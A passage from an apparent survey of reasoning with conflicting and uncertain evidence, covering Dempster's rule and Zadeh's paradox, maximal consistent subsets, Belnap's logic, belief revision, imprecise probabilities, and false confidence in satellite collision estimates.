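When reports contradict each other, an agent can ask how many of them it has to doubt. In another of Pichon's examples, three sources report on an aircraft. The first reports "airplane", the second "airplane or glider", and the third "glider or helicopter".

| Assumption | Remaining possibilities |
|---|---|
| all three reports are right | none |
| at least two are right | airplane, glider |
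| at least one is right | airplane, glider, helicopter |

If the reports "airplane" and "airplane or glider" are both right, the aircraft is an airplane. If "airplane or glider" and "glider or helicopter" are both right, it is a glider. "Airplane" contradicts "glider or helicopter", so at least one of them is wrong. This contradiction is not evidence against "airplane or glider", but that report may also be wrong. If the aircraft is a helicopter, two of the three reports are wrong, and an agent that assumes at least two are right will wrongly rule out a helicopter.

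Pichon, Destercke and Burger, in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, describe choosing an assumption about the sources as a trade-off between two goals. A result is *consistent* if it leaves at least one possibility, and it becomes more *specific* as it leaves fewer. Nobody can trust an inconsistent result, and a very unspecific one doesn't help anyone decide. Weakening the assumption can only add possibilities, so it makes the result more consistent but less specific. Their procedure therefore starts by trusting every source, then weakens the assumption one step at a time until the result is consistent.

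If the reports are mass functions, consistency becomes a matter of degree. Pichon and his co-authors measure it by the highest plausibility that the combined result gives any single possibility. They suggest stopping once this figure reaches a threshold, and consider 0.8 a good compromise. They applied the method to a nuclear safety project in which ten organizations had estimated quantities for a power plant and nobody had a reliable way to rate the organizations. For one quantity, consistency was 0.19 assuming all ten were reliable, 0.81 assuming nine out of ten were, and 1 assuming eight out of ten were. A threshold of 0.8 would have required doubting only one organization.

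The procedure in effect assumes that as few sources as possible are wrong. That is reasonable if the sources are usually right and make their mistakes independently. It fails if several sources repeat the same mistake, because the procedure can then reject a source that is right.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's objection

*Dempster's rule* is the standard way to combine mass functions from independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. If the sets share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the other products so that they add up to 1. If K is the total conflict, the combined mass on a non-empty set A is

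m(A) = (the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all sets B and C whose intersection is A) / (1 − K).

Lotfi Zadeh objected to the rule in 1979 and returned to the subject in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Shared diagnosis |
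|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis | concussion | 0.9801 | none |
| meningitis | tumour | 0.0099 | none |
| tumour | concussion | 0.0099 | none |
| tumour | tumour | 0.0001 | tumour |

The conflict is 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumour gets a mass of 1. Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, but the combined result makes it certain. This result hardly depends on the exact numbers. Dezert, Tchamova and Han get it with 0.9 and 0.1 in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*.

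The result follows from the zeros in the reports. The first doctor gives concussion no mass, which rules it out, and the second doctor rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only a tumour is left. Bayes' rule would give the same conclusion if the agent accepted the same zeros. The mistake is to keep trusting both doctors completely after they have almost contradicted each other.

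Dezert and colleagues also give an example in which the second doctor's report makes no difference. The first doctor divides the mass between "meningitis" and "meningitis or concussion". The second divides it between "meningitis or concussion", "tumour" and "any of the three". Dempster's rule returns the first report unchanged, however strongly the second favours a tumour. Dezert and colleagues call this abnormal, but it has the same cause as before. The first doctor has completely ruled out a tumour, and the second offers no evidence for choosing between the other two diseases.

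### Replies to Zadeh

One reply is to keep the conflict visible. Smets left out the rescaling, so in Zadeh's example a mass of 0.9999 stays on the empty set. *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) explains that he assumed an "open world", in which the true answer may be missing from the list, for example because the patient has a fourth disease. In *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination of belief functions?*, Lefèvre and Elouedi look for ways to keep this mass as a warning.

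But the warning can be a false alarm. Martin points out in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that mass on the empty set is not really conflict. Suppose ten doctors all give 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to concussion. They agree perfectly, but combining their reports puts a mass of 0.998 on the empty set, because every product that mixes the two diseases goes there.

The agent can instead discount the reports before combining them, so that the contradiction counts as evidence against the sources. Suppose it gives each doctor a 0.01 chance of being unreliable. Dempster's rule then assigns about 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and 0.015 to a tumour, with the remaining 0.005 on the full set. The probability that both doctors are reliable falls from 0.98 to 0.005, because both could be reliable only if the patient had a tumour, which each considered very unlikely.

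*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting as an ad hoc repair after the rule gives a strange result, and denies that discounting beforehand solves every problem. The first point is fair, because an agent that picks the discount rate after seeing the result can get almost any answer. But the doctors in Zadeh's example are fallible, so some discount was justified before either gave a diagnosis, and even a very small one is enough to avoid the strange result.

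Others reconsider the list of possibilities. The computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lay in Zadeh's model of the case. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* develops this idea by treating the doctors as answering different questions, one choosing between meningitis and a tumour and the other between concussion and a tumour. If the patient has a disease that at least one of them diagnosed, "meningitis or concussion" gets a mass of 0.98, and the plausibility of a tumour is 0.02. *DSmT* replies that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original. That is true, but a doctor who never considered concussion has not ruled it out, so the modified example may be closer to what the doctors meant.

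Some critics would replace the rule. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several alternatives on the version with 0.9 and 0.1. Ronald Yager's rule assigns all the conflict, 0.99, to the full set. A rule by Dubois and Henri Prade assigns each conflicting product to the two diseases involved, so "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.81. Both avoid the false certainty, but Yager's result is almost completely uninformative.

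Dezert and colleagues designed a circuit to argue for averaging the reports. It has three lamps, one for each diagnosis, and two branches, each of which divides its current among the lamps in the proportions of one doctor's report. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps each get about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp gets 10%. Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But a circuit that adds currents could only have produced an average, so it does not test how an agent should combine two reports about a single hidden fact, such as which disease a patient has.

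### Why anything follows from a contradiction

Contradictions cause a worse problem in classical logic because any conclusion follows from them. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and contradictory premises can never all be true. Suppose a bookshop's files list order 3 as both paid and not paid. Since the order is paid, the statement "order 3 is paid or John has nine children" is true. But the order is also not paid, so John must have nine children.

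Arieli (1999), in *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, concludes that classical logic is useless for inconsistent data and divides the alternatives into two groups. *Coherent* methods restore consistency and reason only from a consistent part of the data. *Paraconsistent* methods keep all the data and weaken the logic so that a contradiction no longer implies every statement.

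One of Perlis's examples is small enough to compare these methods. Roberta, now a robot, has a piece of paper with the combination of a lock written on it. She tries the number and the lock stays shut. She then has four beliefs:

- Paper: a number is written on the paper.
- Lock: the lock's combination opens it.
- Copy: the written number is the lock's combination.
- Trial: the written number does not open the lock.

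Lock and Copy together imply that the written number opens the lock, which contradicts Trial. Paper plays no part in the contradiction.

### Maximal consistent subsets

In 1970, Rescher and the logician Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from *maximal consistent subsets*, groups of premises that are consistent but would become inconsistent if the agent added any other premise. Roberta's beliefs have three:

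- Paper, Lock and Copy
- Paper, Lock and Trial
- Paper, Copy and Trial

A cautious agent accepts only what follows from all three subsets. Roberta can still believe that there is a number on the paper, and that at most one of Lock, Copy and Trial is false, but she can no longer rely on any one of those three. A bolder agent accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. It would accept both that the number opens the lock and that it does not, so it must avoid combining its conclusions.

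For the three aircraft reports, the cautious method gives "airplane or glider", the same answer as assuming that at least two are right. The two methods differ when sources agree. If two sources report "airplane" and a third reports "helicopter", assuming that at least two are right gives "airplane". The cautious method gives "airplane or helicopter", because one maximal consistent subset contains the two matching reports and the other contains the third. It ignores how many sources agree, which is an advantage if one of the matching reports is a copy of the other.

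The method needs no information about the sources, but it cannot identify which of Roberta's three beliefs is wrong unless she ranks the subsets, for example by how reliable their members are. Its results also depend on how she divides her information into premises. If she had stored Paper and Copy as a single statement, one of the subsets would have excluded both, and under the cautious method she could no longer believe that there is a number on the paper. The number of subsets can also grow very fast. Twenty unrelated pairs of contradictory statements produce 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million.

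### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a paraconsistent logic for computers that receive information from several sources. For each statement, the computer records separately whether a source has affirmed it and whether a source has denied it, which gives four possible values.

| Affirmed | Denied | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | a number is written on the paper |
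| no | yes | false | the paper is blank |
| yes | yes | both | the written number opens the lock |
| no | no | neither | the lock is Swiss |

"Both" means that Roberta has information that the written number opens the lock and information that it does not. It does not mean that both are true. A system with a single value for "unknown", such as SQL, cannot distinguish this from having no information. The difference matters because an agent with no information should look for some, whereas one with conflicting information should find out which source is wrong.

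In Belnap's logic, the argument about John's children is invalid because its premises are affirmed but its conclusion is not. "Order 3 is paid" has the value "both", so the premises "order 3 is paid or John has nine children" and "order 3 is not paid" count as affirmed. Nobody has affirmed the conclusion that John has nine children.

Belnap's logic also rejects useful arguments of the same form. If Mary paid for order 1 or order 2, and she did not pay for order 1, people naturally conclude that she paid for order 2. Belnap's logic rejects this conclusion even when the data contain no contradiction, because it allows for statements that are both affirmed and denied. Arieli developed logics that avoid this loss by considering only some assignments of values to statements, such as those with as few contradictions as possible. Some of these logics give the same conclusions as classical logic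 when the data are consistent, but still don't let everything follow when the data are contradictory.

The only input Belnap's method needs is what the agent has been told. It limits what follows from a contradiction but doesn't identify which premise is wrong, so Roberta would still have to decide what to dial.

### Belief revision

The theory of *belief revision* describes how an agent should change its beliefs when it accepts a new statement that may contradict them. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out its best-known principles in 1985, which philosophers call the *AGM postulates* after their initials. The six basic postulates state what must be true after an agent revises its beliefs by a new statement N:

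- Closure: the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.
- Success: it believes N.
- Inclusion: it believes nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs together with N.
- Vacuity: if N is compatible with its old beliefs, it keeps them all.
- Consistency: its beliefs are consistent, unless N contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: if two statements are logically equivalent, revising by either gives the same result.

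Two further postulates connect revising by "N and M" with revising by N and then adding M.

Suppose Roberta believes Paper, Lock and Copy, and then accepts Trial. Success requires her to believe Trial, and consistency requires her to give up Lock or Copy, but the postulates do not determine which. Logicians have proved that any method that satisfies all eight postulates amounts to ranking possible situations by plausibility and, when the agent accepts N, keeping only the most plausible situations in which N is true. If Roberta finds a copying mistake more plausible than a broken lock, she gives up Copy. If the lock is rusty, she may give up Lock instead.

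The agent thus needs a plausibility ranking before it can reject an old belief, and under the success postulate it can never reject the new one. Perlis calls this preference for new beliefs a "recency prejudice" and argues that people do not reason that way. In one example, a man thinks he sees his wife drive past in her car, although he knows it is being repaired. He then notices that the license plate is not hers, so his old belief was right and the new one was wrong. Roberta likewise dials the number several times before she fully accepts Trial.

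Perlis's objection is sound for raw reports and observations. The postulates are better suited to statements an agent has already checked and decided to trust, and the agent needs another method to make that decision.

### Truth maintenance

The AGM postulates treat an agent's beliefs as a single body, with no record of which ones the agent derived from others. A *truth maintenance system*, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores the statements that support each conclusion a program draws, so the program can trace any conclusion back to its assumptions.

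Roberta's belief in Trial is itself a conclusion, which she drew from seeing that the lock stayed shut and assuming that she had dialled the number correctly.

| Conclusion | Supported by |
|---|---|
| the written number opens the lock | Lock, Copy |
| the written number does not open the lock | the lock stayed shut, Dialling (she dialled correctly) |

When the system finds that the two conclusions contradict each other, it traces both back to the assumptions behind them. If Roberta has no doubt that the lock stayed shut, then at least one of Lock, Copy and Dialling must be false. The record doesn't specially protect the new evidence, so it meets Perlis's objection. It also shows what else she must withdraw. If she gives up Copy, the system withdraws her conclusion that the written number opens the lock and anything she concluded from it, such as that she can fetch the contents of the safe.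 It keeps any conclusion that has other support.

A truth maintenance system needs a complete record of the agent's reasons, including assumptions as ordinary as Dialling. If Roberta had never recorded that assumption, the system could not have identified it as a possible source of the contradiction. Even with a complete record, the system can only list the assumptions that might be wrong, and Roberta needs further evidence to choose among them.

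A second contradiction can provide that evidence. Suppose Roberta finds a locksmith's invoice that gives a different combination. Then either Copy is false or the invoice is wrong. Copy is the only assumption in both contradictions, so giving it up resolves them, but if Copy is true, there must be two separate errors. If Lock, Copy, Dialling and the invoice each started with an independent 0.05 chance of being wrong, the first contradiction raises the probability that Copy is false to 0.35, and the second raises it to 0.92.

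Perlis thinks that a contradiction, once noticed, is often an agent's best guide to what to do next. Roberta can use her list of suspects to decide which tests are worth making. Dialling the written number again checks only whether she misdialled the first time. Dialling the number on the invoice is a better test, because if the lock opens, she learns that the lock works and that the number on the paper was wrong.

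## Whether one number can express confidence

Someone can assign heads a probability of 0.5 after recording a thousand tosses, half of them heads, or with no evidence at all, as with the unknown coin in Naderian's example. Many philosophers and computer scientists conclude that a report of confidence needs a second number. Others reply that ordinary probabilities already represent this difference in evidence.

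### Balance, weight and specificity

John Maynard Keynes, in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence may raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. The thousand tosses left the probability of heads at 0.5 but greatly increased its weight.

Weight matters when an agent decides whether to look for more evidence. Suppose the agent will win one euro for correctly guessing a coin toss, and may watch one toss first. If it has never seen the coin and considers every degree of bias equally likely, the second toss will match the first with probability 2/3. Watching therefore raises its expected winnings from 0.50 to 0.67 euros. For the coin with a thousand recorded tosses, watching one more adds less than a tenth of a cent.

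In 2005 the philosopher James Joyce separated three features of evidence. Its *balance* is how strongly it favours a claim over the claim's negation, its *weight* is how much of it there is, and its *specificity* is how well it distinguishes the claim from the alternatives. Evidence can have a lot of weight and still be unspecific. If a thousand reliable sensor readings all indicate "glider or helicopter", the agent has a lot of evidence about the aircraft but none about which of the two it is.

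Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example of evidence that is neither heavy nor specific. A stranger takes three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. We have to judge how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no statistics about such people, and the case has no symmetry that would justify an equal split. Many philosophers would answer with a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8, but Elga thinks the answer should be a single number.

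### Lower and upper probabilities

An agent with an *imprecise probability* has a set of probability assignments instead of one. The lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives a claim are the claim's *lower* and *upper probability*. When evidence arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each assignment separately. Belief and plausibility are special cases of lower and upper probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys the long history of these models.

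Even an agent with no information has to leave some assignments out of its starting set, because if it started with every possible assignment, it could never learn. Some assignments are so strongly biased towards heads or tails that a thousand tosses hardly change them, so the range of probabilities for the next toss would stay at 0 to 1. Ryan Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, cites this result as a reason to look for methods that don't rely on Bayes' rule.

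The statistician Peter Walley's remedy was to limit how stubborn the assignments can be. Each one treats the agent's starting opinion as equivalent to k imaginary tosses, and the assignments differ only in how many of those were heads. After w real tosses, of which w⁺ were heads, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

w⁺ / (w + k) and (w⁺ + k) / (w + k).

With k = 1, the range is 0 to 1 for a coin the agent has never seen and 0.4995 to 0.5005 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Its width is k / (w + k), where w is the number of tosses, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Peden explores this use of imprecision as a measure of weight in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*.

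### Counting evidence in NARS

The computer scientist Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for agents that never have enough knowledge or time. It stores two numbers with each statement. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, then

frequency = w⁺ / w,
confidence = w / (w + k).

Wang's "confidence" measures the weight of evidence, not how strongly the agent believes the statement. It approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it. The two numbers also determine the range within which the frequency must remain after k further observations. This range has the same bounds as Walley's, and its width is 1 minus Wang's confidence. The table uses k = 1.

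| Evidence | Frequency | Wang's confidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undefined | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 success in 1 trial | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 90 successes in 100 trials | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.891 to 0.901 |
| 500 successes in 1,000 trials | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |

The second number is useful when an agent combines reports. Suppose one source reports one success in one trial and another reports 90 in 100. If these were different trials, NARS adds the counts and gets 91 in 101, a frequency of 0.901. An agent that stored only the frequencies, 1 and 0.9, might average them and get 0.95. As with MYCIN's certainty factors, adding the counts is wrong if both reports included some of the same trials, so NARS also records where its evidence came from.

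Two weaknesses remain. The evidence does not determine k, and doubling k almost doubles the width of the range when there are many trials. The counts also measure the weight of the evidence but not its specificity. Finding two tubes of toothpaste among three objects from a stranger's bag gives a frequency of 0.67 and a range of 0.5 to 0.75, the same as two heads in three coin tosses, although the three objects are a much poorer guide to the fourth object than the tosses are to the fourth toss.

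### Elga's bets

Elga argues that no good rule tells an agent with a range of probabilities how to act. Suppose an agent's probability for rain tomorrow is 0.1 to 0.8. Somebody offers it two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

The agent knows that it will be offered both bets and will learn nothing about the weather between the offers. Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. An agent with a single probability p gains on average from Bet A if p is below 0.6 and from Bet B if p is above 0.4, so it always has reason to accept at least one. For the agent with the range, each bet gains money on average under some probabilities in the range and loses money under others. If the agent is therefore allowed to refuse either bet, it can refuse both and forgo a certain $5, which Elga considers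 irrational.

Elga rejects several rules that would prevent this. One rule has the agent bet as if its probability were the midpoint, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, and Elga sees no more basis for that exact price than for an exact probability. Another rule narrows the agent's range to 0.6 to 0.8 when it refuses Bet A, so that it accepts Bet B. Elga objects that, by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would be a reason to expect rain. A third rule treats refusing Bet B as wrong only if the agent has already refused Bet A. Elga replies that an agent that cares only about money stands to win or lose the same amounts on Bet B whether or not it refused Bet A.

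Isaac Levi, a leading defender of imprecise probability, accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Others hold that a rational agent sticks to a plan it had good reason to make, such as a plan to accept at least one of the bets. Chandler replies that Elga has not shown that only precise probabilities satisfy Elga's principle. Chandler also argues that at least one version of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker principle.

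The planning reply is convincing for an agent that knows both offers in advance because, whether or not it rains, accepting both bets is better than refusing both. Elga's argument also does little to rule out ranges in reports. A forecaster who tells a farmer that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.8 is not betting, and the farmer can still use one number when deciding whether to harvest. If the farmer uses the midpoint, 0.45, it is a convention for making the decision and does not imply that the evidence supports exactly that number.

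### When evidence widens the range

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White published an example in which new evidence makes an imprecise opinion worse. In a version of it, Roberta has no idea whether her lock is Swiss. A friend who knows the answer writes "Swiss" on one side of a fair coin and "not Swiss" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He paints over the coin's original markings so that Roberta cannot tell heads from tails, then tosses it. It lands with "Swiss" facing up.

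Before the toss, Roberta's probability was exactly 0.5 for heads and 0 to 1 for "Swiss". She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the lock is Swiss, so the two claims must have the same probability. Take any assignment in her set and call its probability for "Swiss" c. It gives a probability of c/2 to the lock being Swiss and the coin landing heads, and (1 − c)/2 to the lock not being Swiss and the coin landing tails. These are the only ways for "Swiss" to land face up, and they add up to 1/2. Bayes' rule therefore gives

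P(heads given "Swiss" up) = (c/2) / (1/2) = c.

Since c can be anything from 0 to 1, her probability for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this *dilation*. The same would have happened if "not Swiss" had landed up, because the probability of heads would then have been 1 − c. So Roberta knows before the toss that seeing the result will leave her with no opinion about whether the coin landed heads, even though she knows it is fair. White concludes that she should keep 0.5 for heads and should never have had a range for "Swiss".

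Defenders of imprecise probability answer that the side facing up is evidence about heads. Anyone who knows that the lock is Swiss can infer from it that the coin landed heads. Roberta has the same evidence but does not know whether it supports heads or tails. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows a rational agent to lose opinions as it gathers evidence, so dilation is not just an artefact of using sets of probabilities.

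Their result makes dilation a poor reason to reject imprecise probability, but White's example reveals a practical risk. If Roberta played this game many times with different claims, the coin would land heads in about half the games, so an agent that ignored the writing and kept to 0.5 would be calibrated. An agent that updated every probability assignment in its set would end up with a range too wide to be useful on any toss. The example also shows that imprecision is a limited measure of the weight of evidence, since after the toss Roberta has more evidence but a wider range.

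### Scoring a range

A scoring rule rates forecasts by comparing them with what happens. The *Brier score* penalizes a forecast r by (1 − r)² if the event occurs and by r² if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is smallest at r = 0.7, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A rule with this property is *strictly proper*.

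Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule can use a single number to score forecasts made up of lower and upper probabilities. For a single event, a rule gives each forecast two penalties, one if the event occurs and one if it does not. Under the Brier score, the penalty pairs for precise forecasts from 0 to 1 form a continuous curve, along which one penalty falls as the other rises. A range needs its own pair of penalties. If that pair lies above the curve, some precise forecast does better whether or not the event occurs, so nobody would report the range. If it lies below the curve, the range does better than some precise forecast in both cases, so nobody would report that forecast. If it lies on the curve, the range gets the same penalties as a precise forecast, so the score does not distinguish between them.

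The same three authors replied with a proper rule that scores ranges in stages, using a second score to break ties in the first. It works for agents that compare options by their worst expected result. An evaluator can also check whether events forecast at 0.6 to 0.8 occur between 60% and 80% of the time, but a forecaster who always reports 0 to 1 passes that test. The theorem is a more serious problem for ranges than Elga's bets are, because it removes the simplest way to reward a forecaster for reporting the right range.

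### Resistance to new evidence

Defenders of precise probabilities reply that weight already shows in how firmly a probability resists new evidence. If an agent starts by considering every degree of bias equally probable, its probability for heads after s heads in n tosses is

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

a formula known as Laplace's *rule of succession*. This gives 0.5 for both the unfamiliar coin and the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If each coin then lands heads twenty times in a row, the probability rises to 21/22, or about 0.95, for the first coin, but only to 521/1,022, or about 0.51, for the second.

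The difference exists even before the new tosses. The probability that the next two tosses will both be heads is 1/3 for the unfamiliar coin and almost exactly 1/4 for the other. So the agent needs only one number for each claim, as long as it has numbers for enough claims.

This answer explains how an agent can represent weight internally, but it does not help someone who receives only the report "heads, 0.5", because that person cannot tell which coin the report is about. Resistance also depends on the starting opinion, so a stubborn agent with no evidence can resist twenty heads as firmly as a well-informed one. The probability of 1/3 for two heads comes from treating every bias as equally probable, which is the principle of indifference again. Walley's model with k = 1 and the imaginary toss split evenly between heads and tails gives 3/8 instead.

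### More confidence from worse data

The discussion so far has concerned what a single number leaves out. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the number can also mislead. Satellite operators use tracking data to compute the probability that two objects will collide. In a simplified case, the tracking error has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ in each of two directions, and the calculation favours no position in advance. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects. If the estimated miss distance is zero, the probability of a collision is

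1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²).

The table applies this formula to a combined radius of 10 metres.

| Tracking error σ | Probability of collision | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 10 m | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 20 m | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The best estimate in every row is a direct hit, yet worse data make the operator more confident of safety. Any other estimate would make a collision even less probable, so an operator whose tracking error is 100 metres will always be at least 99.5% confident that the objects will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. Balch and his co-authors note that errors of hundreds of metres are normal.

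Engineers call this *probability dilution*. The arithmetic would be right if the orbits themselves varied. A satellite on a collision course would probably miss if an operator gave it a strong push in a random direction. But a large tracking error does not move the satellite. The problem arises because probabilities must add up to 1, which prevents an agent with poor data from giving a low probability to both "collision" and "miss".

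Reacting to very small probabilities only partly solves the problem. A NASA team treated collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold detects about 91% of impending collisions when the tracking error is ten times the objects' combined radius, but only 65% of head-on collisions when the error is twenty times that radius. When the error is more than about 34 times the radius, the threshold detects no collisions, because even an estimated direct hit gives a probability below 0.00044.

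### The false confidence theorem

The *false confidence theorem* generalizes the satellite case. It applies to any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as a distance. Whatever the true value is, there is some false claim about it to which the method will give a probability of at least 0.99 in at least 95% of the data sets it might receive. The same holds for any other probability below 1 and any other rate below 100%.

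The proof uses a very small interval around the true value. The claim that the quantity lies outside this interval is false. But a smooth distribution puts very little probability on a small enough interval, so it almost always gives the false claim a high probability.

Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, call false confidence unsettling for anyone who draws inferences from such distributions. An obvious objection is that the proof uses contrived claims, such as that a distance differs from 73.2 metres by more than a millionth of a millimetre, which nobody needs to know. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense obvious that such claims exist, and that this is why many statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously.

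Martin responds by identifying less contrived claims. A region is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does. Martin proves that, when errors are bell-shaped, the standard method is biased towards the false claim that the unknown lies outside a convex region if the truth is on the region's curved edge. "The satellites will miss" is a claim of this kind, because the positions that mean a collision form a disc. If the true distance equals σ, the method always gives a probability above 0.6 to the false claim that the distance is greater. Claims with a straight boundary, such as "the second satellite will pass to the left of the first", are safe from this bias. Martin suspects that any other boundary causes at least a mild bias, but nobody has proved it.

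The problem also occurs in nontrivial cases outside orbital mechanics, even though the theorem may be trivial in its general form. In his 2025 review, Martin simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points scattered around a straight line that crosses zero at −3. A standard Bayesian analysis often gave a high probability to the false claim that the line crosses zero somewhere above −1.

### Confidence distributions and correct priors

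Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation misleads satellite operators, but they blame the Bayesian method rather than probability itself. They recommend a *confidence distribution*, constructed directly for the distance between the satellites so that its intervals contain the true distance at their stated rates.

They simulated satellites that would only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2, and drew 100,000 measurements at each level of error. Their method assigned a miss a probability above 0.95 in only about 5% of cases. The Bayesian method did so increasingly often as the error grew. For a measured distance of 5 and a σ of 2.5, their method puts the probability of a collision at 0.22, while the Bayesian method puts it just under 0.05.

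Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that confidence distributions work only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2". They simulated a true distance of 2 and tested the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. The confidence distribution tended to give this claim a high probability. They accept that satellite operators need only one-sided claims. Confidence distributions therefore solve the operators' problem, but an agent that used one to answer every question about the distance would still be confidently wrong about some.

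A Bayesian can make the more basic objection that the theorem holds the truth fixed and describes how often the data will mislead. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats false confidence as a consequence of a wrong prior, because Bayesian probabilities are reliable on average if the true values follow the prior distribution. If the operator's prior were right, about five in every thousand encounters with a computed probability of 0.005 would end in a collision. The low probability would be accurate, because most objects that pass near each other miss. Balch and his co-authors instead ask what share of actual collisions the operator would fail to predict, which can be large even if the probabilities are calibrated.

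Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on whether the agent has a well-founded prior. Satellite operators' usual formula treats all positions as equally probable in advance, and nobody derived that assumption from records of past encounters. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up the computed probabilities may not give the true long-run frequency of collisions.

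### A range for the collision

Martin's alternative uses degrees of possibility, as does the weakest-link rule for tentative premises. A candidate position's degree of possibility is the probability that, if that position were the true one, an estimate would fall at least as far from it as the actual estimate did. In the satellite example, a candidate at distance d from the estimate gets exp(−d² / 2σ²).

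Suppose again that the estimated miss distance is zero, the combined radius is 10 metres and σ is 100 metres. A collision has a possibility of 1, because the estimate itself is a direct hit. The least surprising miss is 10 metres from the estimate, so a miss has a possibility of exp(−0.005), or 0.995, and the necessity of a collision is 1 minus that, or 0.005. The agent therefore reports a range of 0.005 to 1 for a collision. The lower bound equals the Bayesian probability, and the upper bound means that the data do not count against a collision. With σ at 10 metres, the range is 0.39 to 1.

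The method guarantees that, for any false claim, the chance that its necessity exceeds 0.95 is at most 5%. No single probability distribution can match this guarantee. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, attribute the difference to how probability theory and possibility theory treat a claim that covers many cases. "The satellites will miss" is true in a huge number of possible positions. Each is improbable, but their probabilities add up to a large total. Possibility theory takes the highest degree of possibility among the cases instead of the sum, so an agent cannot create support for a claim just by listing more ways for it to be true.

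An operator could use the guarantee to limit missed collisions to 5% by moving the satellite unless the necessity of a miss exceeds 0.95. With a radius of 10 metres and a σ of 100 metres, the operator would move it whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 255 metres. Most of those manoeuvres would probably be unnecessary. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, who worked for NASA's collision-risk programme, acknowledge in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that the usual probability can create a false sense of safety when tracking is poor. They still conclude that operators should treat it like any other collision probability when deciding whether to act, partly because they see practical reasons to assume a miss until the data indicate otherwise. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024)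 complain that many proposed replacements don't go beyond theory.

Their position is a reasonable policy on manoeuvres, but it does not justify reporting "99.5% safe". An operator who sees "0.005 to 1" can still decide not to move, and also learns that better tracking data would be useful. For users who want ordinary probabilities, Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, derives a probability distribution from the degrees of possibility. Intervals from this distribution contain the true value at their stated rate, but the conversion necessarily loses some of the original method's other guarantees.

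### Second-order uncertainty in machine learning

An ordinary image classifier outputs one probability for each class. A *second-order* method also represents how uncertain those probabilities are. One popular second-order method, *evidential deep learning*, trains a neural network to output an amount of evidence for each class, much like Wang's counts. NARS gets its counts from observations, but a network has to learn these amounts from a training score that rewards the right ones.

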